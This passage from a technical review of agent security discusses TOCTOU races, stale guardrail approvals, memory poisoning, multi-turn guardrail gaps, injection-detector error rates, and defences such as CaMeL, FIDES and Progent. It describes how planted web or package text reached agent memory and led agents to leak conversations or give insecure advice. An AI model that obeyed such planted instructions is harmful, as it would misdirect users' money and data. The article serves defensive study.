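| Supplier marks the invoice as withdrawn | No | Blocks | Pays |
| Company cancels the order in a separate system | No | Pays | Pays |

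Adding a condition about the order would help with the last row but may not be enough. In one of the extra hazards, an agent deletes a file just as another program starts to depend on it. When the two operations overlapped, a condition that checked for dependencies failed in all 100 trials because the database evaluated it against a slightly older state. The unsafe deletions stopped only when both programs had to take the same lock first.

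Zheng and colleagues also found that the agent program should supply the version number instead of the model. When the model included the number in its proposed action, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some models often wrote a number other than the one they were shown, and the check passed when a harmful change happened to bring the record up to that number. The failures disappeared when the agent program kept the number itself. The models tested were small, and those that copied the number correctly had few failures or none, but a program can easily store the number.

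Giving an agent better information after a block makes it less likely to try the unsafe action again, though the check would still have to stop each new attempt. The models tried again 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate was 26.6% when they were shown the current record. It fell to 5.2% when they were also told that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when they were told which condition.

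### Several agents, one record

When several agents work on the same data, any of them can make changes that the others don't expect. *S-Bus* (2026) had four agents write to one shared entry, with the latest write replacing earlier ones. In all 20 trials, some of the agents' work disappeared without any error. Databases have long had to prevent this problem, which is known as a lost update.

The blog post *TOCTOU Race Conditions in Multi-Agent Systems* describes a more expensive example, in which one agent handles refunds and another looks for fraud on the same customer accounts. The refund agent checks a stolen account, finds it isn't frozen, and begins a $4,800 refund. Meanwhile, the fraud agent decides to freeze the account, but the refund goes out just before the freeze takes effect. The account ends up marked as frozen, so anyone who looks only at its final state will think the system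 worked.

The post recommends making the check and the refund a single operation that no other agent can interrupt, so that a refund can't go through on an account that is already frozen. But if the refund agent acts before the account is frozen, the money is still paid out. To prevent that, the fraud agent could put a temporary hold on refunds as soon as it detects signs of fraud, before it finishes investigating. The post's author also proposed a requirement for such uninterruptible operations, and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project accepted it into its security standard for AI systems.

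Agents can also conflict without writing to the same place. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), which concerns agents that write software together, distinguishes direct conflicts from stale dependencies. In a direct conflict, another agent has changed the file that this agent is about to edit. In a stale dependency, another agent has changed a different file that this agent relied on when it planned the edit. A version check on the edited file detects only direct conflicts. The agent program therefore needs to record the version of everything the agent read that could affect the edit, and check that none of it has changed before saving the edit.

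### How long a verdict lasts

Guardrails take time to run, and one that uses a language model can take seconds. An action may be safe when the check starts but unsafe by the time it finishes, so adding a careful check can lengthen the gap between checking and acting.

In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) used simulators of five systems that adjust themselves while running, such as a network of wireless sensors. They rechecked approved actions against the state of the system eight steps later and found that between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer acceptable, depending on the simulator. No attacker was involved, and the study excludes prompt injection.

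The researchers recommend that every approval come with a record of what was checked and when, a rule for when it expires or needs another check, and a safe alternative if it has expired. They propose estimating the lifetime from two quantities. The margin m is the distance between the current value and the limit, and v is the average size of recent changes per step. The approval then lasts about

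m / v

steps, up to a fixed maximum. If a ticket costs $500, the limit is $600 and the price has been moving by about $20 per step, the approval lasts 5 steps.

With this rule, the share of approvals that expired before they were used fell to between 0% and 1.8%. These tests used a perfectly accurate initial check to separate the effect of timing from the guardrail's mistakes, so a real guardrail would do worse. In the one simulator where the researchers also compared performance, the rule did not reduce it, but giving every approval the same fixed lifetime reduced it noticeably.

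The estimate works best for values that change gradually, such as the load on a server. Prices and account permissions often stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly. If a ticket has cost $500 all day, v is close to zero and the approval gets the maximum lifetime, even if the airline is about to raise the price to $700.

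## Later turns, stored memory and the limits of checking each item alone

Suppose the developer of the invoice assistant adds a guardrail that checks every item as it enters the context. The assistant can still pay the wrong person, because an item that was harmless when it arrived can cause harm in a later context.

For example, in March the assistant reads something about a supplier and stores the note "Use the new account." The guardrail reasonably passes it, since suppliers do change banks and the note contains nothing suspicious. In April the user asks for the supplier's phone number, and the note has no effect. In May the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, and the note determines which account receives the money.

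Let h(x, C) be true if item x leads to a harmful action in context C. The check in March judged

h(note, C_March)

but the payment depends on

h(note, C_May)

The note is the same in both, so comparing hashes would show no difference. The check is outdated only if we treat it as a check of the note together with the task it affects. That view is more useful here because it suggests checking the note again when the assistant retrieves it for a payment.

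Even in May, the words alone don't show whether the new account is genuine. Knowing whether it came from the user or a stranger's web page would help, but agents often don't keep that information.

### How a stored note loses its source

A model remembers nothing between sessions, so an agent that needs a memory has to save text somewhere and load it again later. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which agents come to write something down:

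- Some text in the context tells the agent to remember a particular thing.
- The developer's standing instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant.
- The conversation grows too long or the session ends, and the agent condenses it into a summary.
- The agent finishes a task and saves the steps as a procedure to reuse.

In the last three cases, the model selects what to keep and can't reliably identify the source of a statement. Even in the first case, the request to remember something may come from a web page.

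Suppose someone edits the supplier's page to say that payments should go to a new account. While the page is in the context, the agent program can still look up which tool call fetched it. But a summary might shorten the statement to "The supplier has a new account", and the stored note might become "Use the new account". The editor's claim now reads like an instruction from the user. Dash and colleagues found that agents typically summarise using prompts that don't ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, and then store the result without another check.

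Summarising can also remove planted text. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that memories that kept whole passages were the easiest to poison, while those that split text into separate facts were harder.

The way an agent retrieves its notes also matters. Dash and colleagues compared OpenClaw with another agent, Hermes, using the same model in both. OpenClaw loads notes only when the agent searches for them. Hermes adds its memory to the system prompt at the start of every session and saves information more readily. In each of 3,240 test cases, the agent did an ordinary task that involved planted content. The researchers then inspected its memory and started a new session with a related request.

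OpenClaw stored the planted content in 34% of cases on average, and Hermes in 67%. Once stored, the content affected the later session 17% of the time for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. The difference is large for two agents using the same model, but the researchers tested only that model and often put the planted text directly into the prompt instead of having the agent fetch it.

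### Memory poisoning in real products

*When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a test of Amazon Bedrock Agents. At the end of each session, this service uses a model to summarise the user's goals and the agent's actions. The service then adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions, for up to 365 days if the developer allows it. The summarised conversation includes tool results.

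The researchers built a travel chatbot with the default memory prompts and had it read a web page they had prepared. The chatbot answered normally, so a check on its replies would have found nothing wrong. But an instruction from the page had ended up in the chatbot's stored summary, and in a later session the chatbot sent the user's conversation to an outside server.

Amazon replied that developers can easily prevent this by turning on Bedrock Guardrails with its prompt-attack setting. Unit 42 ran its test with the guardrails off. The test shows that a summary can carry a planted instruction into a new session, but it did not measure how often Amazon's guardrails would stop one. Unit 42 attributes the problem to prompt injection in general and does not consider it a vulnerability in Bedrock.

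In a second case, Cisco's researchers showed that a malicious software package could rewrite Claude Code's memory files during installation. The version they examined loaded the first 200 lines of those files into the system prompt, where the model treated them as highly authoritative. Claude Code then gave insecure advice, such as recommending that the user store a secret key in the project's source code, and continued to do so in other projects and after the computer restarted.

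Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. The flaw was public and fixed by mid-April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026). The change gives the memories less authority but doesn't stop other programs from editing them. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the computer's user, including scripts that run with the user's permissions, and that users are responsible for vetting the software they install.

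Anthropic has a point, since a malicious package with those permissions could do a lot of damage without touching Claude Code. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a member of the Cisco team calls the change "the right fix for the path we found" but asks how many other tools still trust stored context by default.

Companies also try to influence assistants' memories for advertising. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, and some of these prompts also ask the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and notes that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

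An input check covers this text because it arrives as the user's own message. But the request looks ordinary, and the check can't detect that a company wrote it and the user only clicked a button. The text is therefore attributed to the wrong source before the assistant stores anything.

### Checking at writing, at reading, or both

A check made when the agent saves a note runs only once, but at that point the agent program may still have a record of where the information came from. Checking the note every time the agent retrieves it can take the current request into account and catch changes that bypass the agent's own writing step, as in the Claude Code case, where the package edited the memory files directly.

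Gao and colleagues compared these approaches on ten models with 1,227 test cases of three kinds. In the first, a single note was plainly harmful. In the second, several notes were harmless separately but harmful together. In the third, a note had no effect until a particular kind of request came up, as with the note about the new account. The table shows how often the models gave the answer the attacker wanted.

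| Defence | One harmful note | Several notes together | Note that matters later | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 63% |
| At reading: favour reliable sources | 44% | 17% | 72% | 52% |
| At writing: check for consistency | 5% | 23% | 28% | 20% |
| Both, plus a filter for unusual notes | 4% | 12% | 14% | 11% |

Checking notes when they were written stopped most of the plainly harmful ones but let through many that became harmful later. Checking them when they were read did better only when the attack needed several notes, presumably because leaving out one note was enough to stop the attack. Using both checks gave the best results in every column and lowered accuracy on clean tasks only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%.

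The check used when notes were read ranked them by the reliability of their source, without assessing whether a note was safe to use for the current request, so its weak results don't show that every check at that stage is weak. Checks when notes are written can also do better than 28%, since a language model that judged each note before storage reduced the figure to 19%.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a check that does consider the request. They simulated an office assistant that handles email and calendars, using five memory designs and four models. Without a defence, the assistants stored the planted information 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour in about 60% of cases. An earlier study reported that attacks succeeded even more often, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that the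 earlier tests largely used idealised conditions.

In the strictest version of the check made when a note is written, a model scores the note on seven points, including its source, whether it contains instructions and whether it contradicts other notes. A second model then looks for signs that the note manipulated the first. When notes are read back, another check discards any that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions from an untrusted source.

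The strict check at writing reduced the average share of planted notes the assistant stored to 15% with three of the four models. With the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the assistant still stored 77%. After the researchers added the check at reading, attacks changed the assistant's behaviour less than 12% of the time with the first three models and 20% with Llama.

The first set of figures counts stored notes and the second counts changes in behaviour. Many stored notes never affect anything, so we can infer little from the fall from 15% to under 12% about what the check at reading added. That check probably did help with Llama, where the fall was much larger. The researchers didn't test it alone, so we can't tell from their results which stage matters more.

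Ordinary injection detectors are a poor substitute for either check. Dash and colleagues tested PromptArmor, which asks a large language model to look for planted instructions. It caught 68% of memory-poisoning attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. It caught 84% of attempts with recognisable signs of an attack, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. When Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor with a different model, it caught 85% of messages worded as orders but only 6% of those worded as polite requests or statements.

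### Later messages from the user

A user's later messages can also change what earlier text does. Suppose the assistant asks, "The supplier has a new account. Should I use it?" and the user answers "yes". A guardrail that checks only the newest message processes only a harmless word. In Dash and colleagues' tests, some planted instructions took effect only after the user gave an ordinary reply like this. OpenClaw stored what the attacker wanted in 68% of those cases, its highest rate for any type of attack, and Hermes did so in 76%.

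Some guardrails judge only a single message. The guardrail prompts printed in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025), for example, contain an instruction to assess only the last message in the conversation. Such a check can miss a request that a user has split into innocent-looking parts, or one whose meaning depends on an earlier message, such as "now do the same for the other one".

Most published research on long conversations concerns users who want something the model should refuse, not text planted by outsiders. CoSafe, an evaluation from 2024, used questions that were harmful only because they referred back to earlier messages. *Defensive M2S* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded between 14% and 56% of the time, depending on the model. Newer models may do better, but the range shows how much a model's handling of references can matter.

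Spring's *CVE-2026-41713* (2026) describes a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in Java. A malicious user could write a message that the application saved in its conversation memory and the model misinterpreted in a later turn. Versions 1.0.7 and 1.1.6 fixed the flaw.

The obvious alternative is to check the whole conversation every time. *TRACE* (2026) describes a version of the guardrail Llama Guard 3 adapted to do this. Llama Guard 3 was designed to score single messages, but the adapted version reads the entire conversation after each reply. Its instructions are to treat a harmless-looking message as unsafe if the conversation is heading towards harmful content.

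This requires much more reading. If a conversation has n turns of L tokens each, checking only the new text means reading nL tokens in total, while checking everything after each turn means reading

L × n(n + 1) / 2

In a conversation of 20 turns of 500 tokens each, rechecking the whole conversation after every turn means processing 105,000 tokens in total, compared with 10,000 if each turn is checked once on its own. With twice as many turns, the total for whole-conversation checks would be nearly four times as large.

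The extra context doesn't always help much. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared guardrails on single requests and on conversations that also included the model's reply. In three groups of legal test cases, giving Amazon's Bedrock guardrail the conversation raised the share of unsafe requests it caught from 30% to 32%, from 20% to 28% and from 18% to 25%. False alarms fell in two groups and rose from 2% to 4% in the third. The guardrail still missed more than two-thirds of the unsafe cases in every group, so the amount of text it was given was not its main problem.

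Developers can also give the guardrail a shorter version of the conversation. *Defensive M2S* trains guardrails on compressed conversations, while *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes keeping a running record of warning signs, such as a gradual change of subject or weakening refusals. Both should reduce how much text the guardrail has to process, but a shorter version can leave out where a statement came from, just as a summary in an agent's memory can.

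### How small error rates add up

Even a good guardrail makes mistakes, and an agent that checks every item gives it many opportunities. If a detector wrongly flags a harmless item with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of 2% per check, false alarms would interrupt 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, of attack-free runs with 30 checks. The invoice assistant with three checkpoints, which made 11 checks before paying, would stop in about 20% of attack-free runs. Limiting interruptions to 5% of attack-free runs with 30 checks would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.17%.

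Misses add up in the same way. If the detector misses a hostile item with probability q, the chance that at least one of k hostile items gets through is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a check has a 5% chance of missing each hostile item, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of 10 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The attack may still fail if the model ignores the items that get through.

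Both calculations assume that errors are independent, which is often untrue. A detector that wrongly flags one address-book entry because of its format will probably flag the others too. A 2% false-alarm rate would interrupt only 2% of runs if the false alarms were concentrated in as few runs as possible, but 60% if no run had more than one. The average is 0.6 false alarms per run in both cases.

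If an attacker puts identical text on 10 pages, a detector that always gives the same verdict on the same text will catch all 10 copies or none. An attacker who finds wording that passes can reuse it, so the detector's average miss rate is a poor predictor of how often later attacks will get past it.

### What current detectors catch

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured these errors for 15 detectors on the kind of text an agent reads. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The replay used no language model, so all the tool results were harmless unless Liu added an injection. A third test, BIPIA, used emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

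The table shows five of the detectors. The false-alarm columns are for AgentDojo at each detector's default setting. For the last three columns, Liu adjusted each detector to flag 1% of the harmless items in that test.

| Detector | Harmless results flagged | Tasks with a false alarm | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
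| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

A developer who chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which missed nearly every injection in AgentDojo. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 items from BIPIA and on most of the attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench. In training, those instructions were short prompts rather than parts of tool results. PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks whose text was in its training data and 56% of the others, so training on the attack text didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both sets of agent tasks, had been trained on text that resembled tool results.

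The best of these results are good, but errors still accumulate over repeated checks. On AgentDojo, Horizon-Labs missed 17.8% of injections, compared with 5% in the example above. If its misses were independent, at least one of 10 hostile items would get through about 86% of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 30 checks would interrupt 26% of clean runs. Horizon-Labs' default setting had a lower rate, with no false alarms on AgentDojo and 0.7% on τ-bench.

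Liu's results also show how inaccurate the independence assumption can be. AgentDojo's tasks averaged 3.5 tool results each, and an older detector, Prompt Guard 1, flagged 31.9% of harmless results. If these errors were independent, about 74% of tasks would have had at least one false alarm, but only 53.6% did. For PIGuard, the same calculation gives about 70%, compared with an actual 59.8%. Some of the difference arises because tasks vary in length, but the false alarms probably also cluster in certain tasks.

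Most alarms may be false even with a good detector, because injections are rare. Suppose one tool result in 1,000 contains an injection. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and Horizon-Labs' detection rate on AgentDojo, 1,000 results would produce about 10 false alarms and 0.8 real ones, so about 1 alarm in 13 would be real. Asking the user about every alarm would risk approval fatigue.

Liu describes the detection rates as upper bounds because all the attacks in the study came from public benchmarks, and defences do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

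### How well models resist what gets through

If the detector misses an injection, the model may still ignore it. In Gray Swan's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5%. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported lower figures from a Gray Swan test, of 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different sets of attacks, so their figures may not be comparable.

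Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but a test of this size can't rule out a small failure rate. If the scenarios were independent, a model that failed about 2.3% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all 129.

The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In one coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

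If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attack would almost certainly have worked within 25 tries. More than a fifth of the attacks still hadn't worked after 200, which suggests that the model resisted some attacks consistently and was weak against others. The formula for repeated errors therefore overestimates the risk for some tasks and underestimates it for others, where the model fails far more often than the average suggests.

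A detector and a resistant model can together stop more injections than either would alone. Suppose the detector misses 17.8% of injections and the model, on its own, follows 1%. If these failures are independent, about 0.18% of injections succeed. If the detector misses every injection that the model would follow, 1% succeed and the detector adds no protection. The true figure is probably in between, since a polite, plausible sentence may well get past both.

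A detector is still worth using because it requires no change to the model or the agent and can stop many crude or recycled attacks before the model reads them. It can also alert a developer that someone is targeting the agent. But a low average failure rate does not offer enough protection if a single mistake can lead the agent to send a large payment. Liu recommends using detectors as a filter alongside designs that restrict what untrusted data can make an agent do.

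## Limiting what untrusted text can cause

A detector can only stop planted text that it recognises. Another approach is to assume that some planted text will reach the model, and to limit what any untrusted text can make the agent do. Several such defences resemble the standard fixes for TOCTOU flaws. The table pairs each fix with its nearest counterpart in an agent, and gives the likely result for the sentence on the supplier's page that names a false payee.

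| Fix in ordinary software | Nearest counterpart in an agent | Would it stop the false payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable handle | A fixed payee identifier, such as a record number in the address book | Yes, if the identifier doesn't come from the page |
| Atomic operation | A fused tool that reads the invoice and pays it in one call | No |
| Checked copy | A saved copy of the page, which the agent uses from then on | No, because the copy contains the sentence |
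| Precondition | A conditional action, such as paying only if the total is still under $500 | Only if a condition covers the payee |
| Dropped privileges | Fewer tools after the agent reads untrusted content | Yes, but the agent can't pay the real supplier either |
| Complete mediation | A check on every action | Only if a rule covers the payee |

A tool that checks and acts in one step, or a saved copy of the page, protects against changes made after the check. Neither stops the planted sentence, because it stays the same throughout. The other measures can help because they restrict the payment itself.

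Dropping privileges may be the most useful comparison. Untrusted text cannot make an agent use a payment tool it no longer has, just as an attacker gained nothing by switching the files once the Unix helper process had dropped its extra privileges. But the helper could still print every file the user was entitled to print, whereas the assistant's whole task was to make a payment, which it could not do without the tool.

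### Losing tools after an untrusted read

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured what this costs. Their software labels each item in the context as trusted or untrusted, depending on its source. The context as a whole is trusted only if everything in it is:

T(Cₜ) = T(m) ∧ T(x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₜ)

where T is true of an item from a trusted source. The formula for text without planted instructions had the same form, but software can't reliably tell whether a page contains one. It can work out T from a record of where each item came from, without judging the words.

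Once the agent reads an untrusted item, the software treats the agent's context as untrusted from then on and refuses consequential tool calls, such as payments. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and none against an agent with these rules, after the researchers corrected some of the benchmark's scoring by hand. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it. FIDES is the researchers' more complex design.

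| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Loses risky tools after an untrusted read | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The simple rule halved the average. It didn't harm the travel tasks because the agent could keep using many travel tools after an untrusted read, as long as no private information reached the wrong people.

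The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A real company has no such list of attacks, so its developers would have to work out which fields an outsider can write to.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between a privileged model, which plans and uses tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model never sees that text, so a web page can't make it add a payment. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, this protects the choice of actions but not the data they use. If the plan already includes a payment, the page can still supply the wrong account number.

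CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, protects the data too. It comes from Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

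1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program that sets out the whole task. It sees no tool results.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which can only return a value.
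4. The interpreter keeps a provenance label with each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter tests the values and their labels against the developer's policies. If the call breaks a policy, it doesn't go ahead unless the user approves it.

CaMeL's planning model writes the program from its initial context, C₀, before any tool result arrives, so a single check on the user's message covers everything the model reads except the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions. If another company writes those descriptions, untrusted text can still reach the model through them.

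*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to prevent succeeded.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains two attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a document that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's designers exclude this case from the attacks it is meant to prevent. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

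Later tests found a larger drop in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each, and CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. Banking is an unusually hard test, however. Costa and colleagues counted 44% of its tasks as requiring the agent to read something before it can choose its actions, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

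The same study paired each banking task with nine attacks, making 144 pairs. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so planning first should normally stop it. In the other 47, an attacker could misuse a call that the plan already contained. Some attacks succeeded with the policies off, but none did with them on. The policies are therefore necessary for about a third of the pairs, but they also halved the number of completed tasks.

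CaMeL can also fail at harmless tasks because the planning model has to write a complete program before seeing any results. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that CaMeL's programs often ran correctly but stopped too soon, for example retrieving the right bill or email but never answering the question or taking the final action. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format, since the model can't write code to process a result without knowing its format.

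Tests with small teams of agents suggest that CaMeL lowers task completion less when the models are stronger. On 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment, with no policies set, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

On a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent passed untrusted text to another as an instruction. Keeping the labels when agents exchange data stopped them all. Most of the improvement came from older models, though. Even without CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5.

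CaMeL may still be useful with recent models, even if its overhead is high. These were standard attacks from a public benchmark, and Gray Swan's tests show that recent models still fail against selected ones. CaMeL's advantage is that no wording on a page can add an action to a plan the model has already written.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues tested, keeps the usual agent loop but replaces untrusted parts of a tool result with placeholders. If the agent opens an email, for instance, the model might see the date and a variable name in place of the message.

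The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, for example to forward an email. It can also ask a separate model with no tools about the hidden text, and the answer goes into another variable. In both cases the context stays trusted and the agent keeps its tools. If the model reads a variable directly, the context becomes untrusted and the stricter rules apply.

Some tasks depend on what the hidden text contains. For example, a user might ask the agent to create a calendar entry if an email requests a meeting. The separate model first outputs only yes or no. A policy can let the planner read this output, since one word from a fixed list can hardly contain an instruction. If the output is yes, the separate model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it.

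FIDES also labels data with the people who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The software refuses to send the summary to anyone else, even if a trusted source requested it.

With GPT-4o, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the agent that lost its tools. The advantage grew to 16 points with o1, an early reasoning model, which handled the variables better. Many of the remaining failures were intentional, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. In others, GPT-4o mixed up variable names or made the context untrusted by calling a tool it didn't need.

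Hiding text can also lead an agent to act on too little information. One user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The model could see a large payment's amount and date but not its description. It judged the payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. AgentDojo counted this as a success, and the agent broke no policy.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses labels in a similar way. A model that reads untrusted text can keep its tools, but the labels restrict which calls it can make afterwards. Garby and colleagues report that this system completed 15 of 21 chat tasks with the policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

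The amount of computation needed depends on how often a system uses its planner. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the two versions completed similar numbers of tasks. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens, while the FIDES version added 29.6 times, because it resent the whole history to the planner at every step.

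Developer tools have started to include labels. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* lets developers give each tool a clearance and compare it with the labels on the data. In Microsoft's example, it may be fine for an agent to post a meeting summary to the messaging service Slack until the agent reads a confidential document. The agent program has to keep track of what the agent has read. Microsoft's announcement gives no figures for blocked attacks or completed tasks.

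### Progent: restricting the tool calls

CaMeL and FIDES both require developers to rebuild much of the agent. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead sits between an existing agent and its tools. Its policies are lists of rules about tool names and arguments. A rule might let the agent search only for emails from a certain sender, or send messages only to a certain person. Ordinary software checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The agent then receives an error message and can try something else.

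A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. The agent may later learn something that calls for different rules, and the language model then proposes an update. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows, and P′ the proposed policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

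A solver checks whether the new policy allows anything the old one didn't. If it doesn't, the update takes effect automatically; otherwise, it needs approval. Planted text may mislead the model that writes the rules but not the solver, so the agent's permissions never grow without approval.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. Progent's first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read other emails and post messages, and someone has to approve the change. After the agent looks up the right Slack account, Progent limits messages to that account without needing approval. If one of the other emails contained an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent would need a new permission to follow it.

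With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In that test, the software approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. The first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every later request, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so this design should interrupt users far less often than asking them to approve every tool call.

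Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds agent security tools, repeated the test using a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to run the agent and to write the rules. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but its effect on task completion was much worse than in the original study. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed under attack.

| Setting | Undefended | Progent |
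|---|---|---|
| Banking | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Chat | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Office | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 45.2 | 27.1 |

The agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A weak model probably writes poor rules, so these drawbacks may be due more to Qwen than to Progent. The sample was also small, with eight tasks in each setting.

The researchers also tried an attack aimed at the model that writes the rules. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. This is encouraging, because attackers who adapted to twelve earlier defences, such as detectors and specially trained models, defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. But the new attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the instruction as routine also made the agent less likely to follow it.

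### The invoice under each design

Suppose the office worker's company has one rule for payments, which is that the payee's account must come from the user or the company's address book. CaMeL's planning model writes a program that fetches the supplier's page, opens the invoice, extracts the payee and the total, and pays if the total is under $500. The values reach the payment tool with these labels:

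| Value | Source | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $500 | User's request | Yes |
| Total of $480 | Invoice | No |
| Payee's account | Supplier's page | No |

The account number came from the page, so the interpreter refuses the payment or asks the user. It would do the same if the page gave the supplier's real account, because the label records where the number came from, not whether it is correct. An attacker therefore gains nothing by rewording the sentence, but an honest supplier can't use the page to tell the assistant where to send the money.

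To pay without asking, the program has to look up the account in the address book by the supplier's name in the user's request. The page then cannot affect who receives the money. The total still comes from the invoice, so the policy has to accept an untrusted amount below the limit. A false invoice could raise the payment to $499, though only to the real supplier. If the policy required a trusted amount as well, the assistant would have to ask about every invoice.

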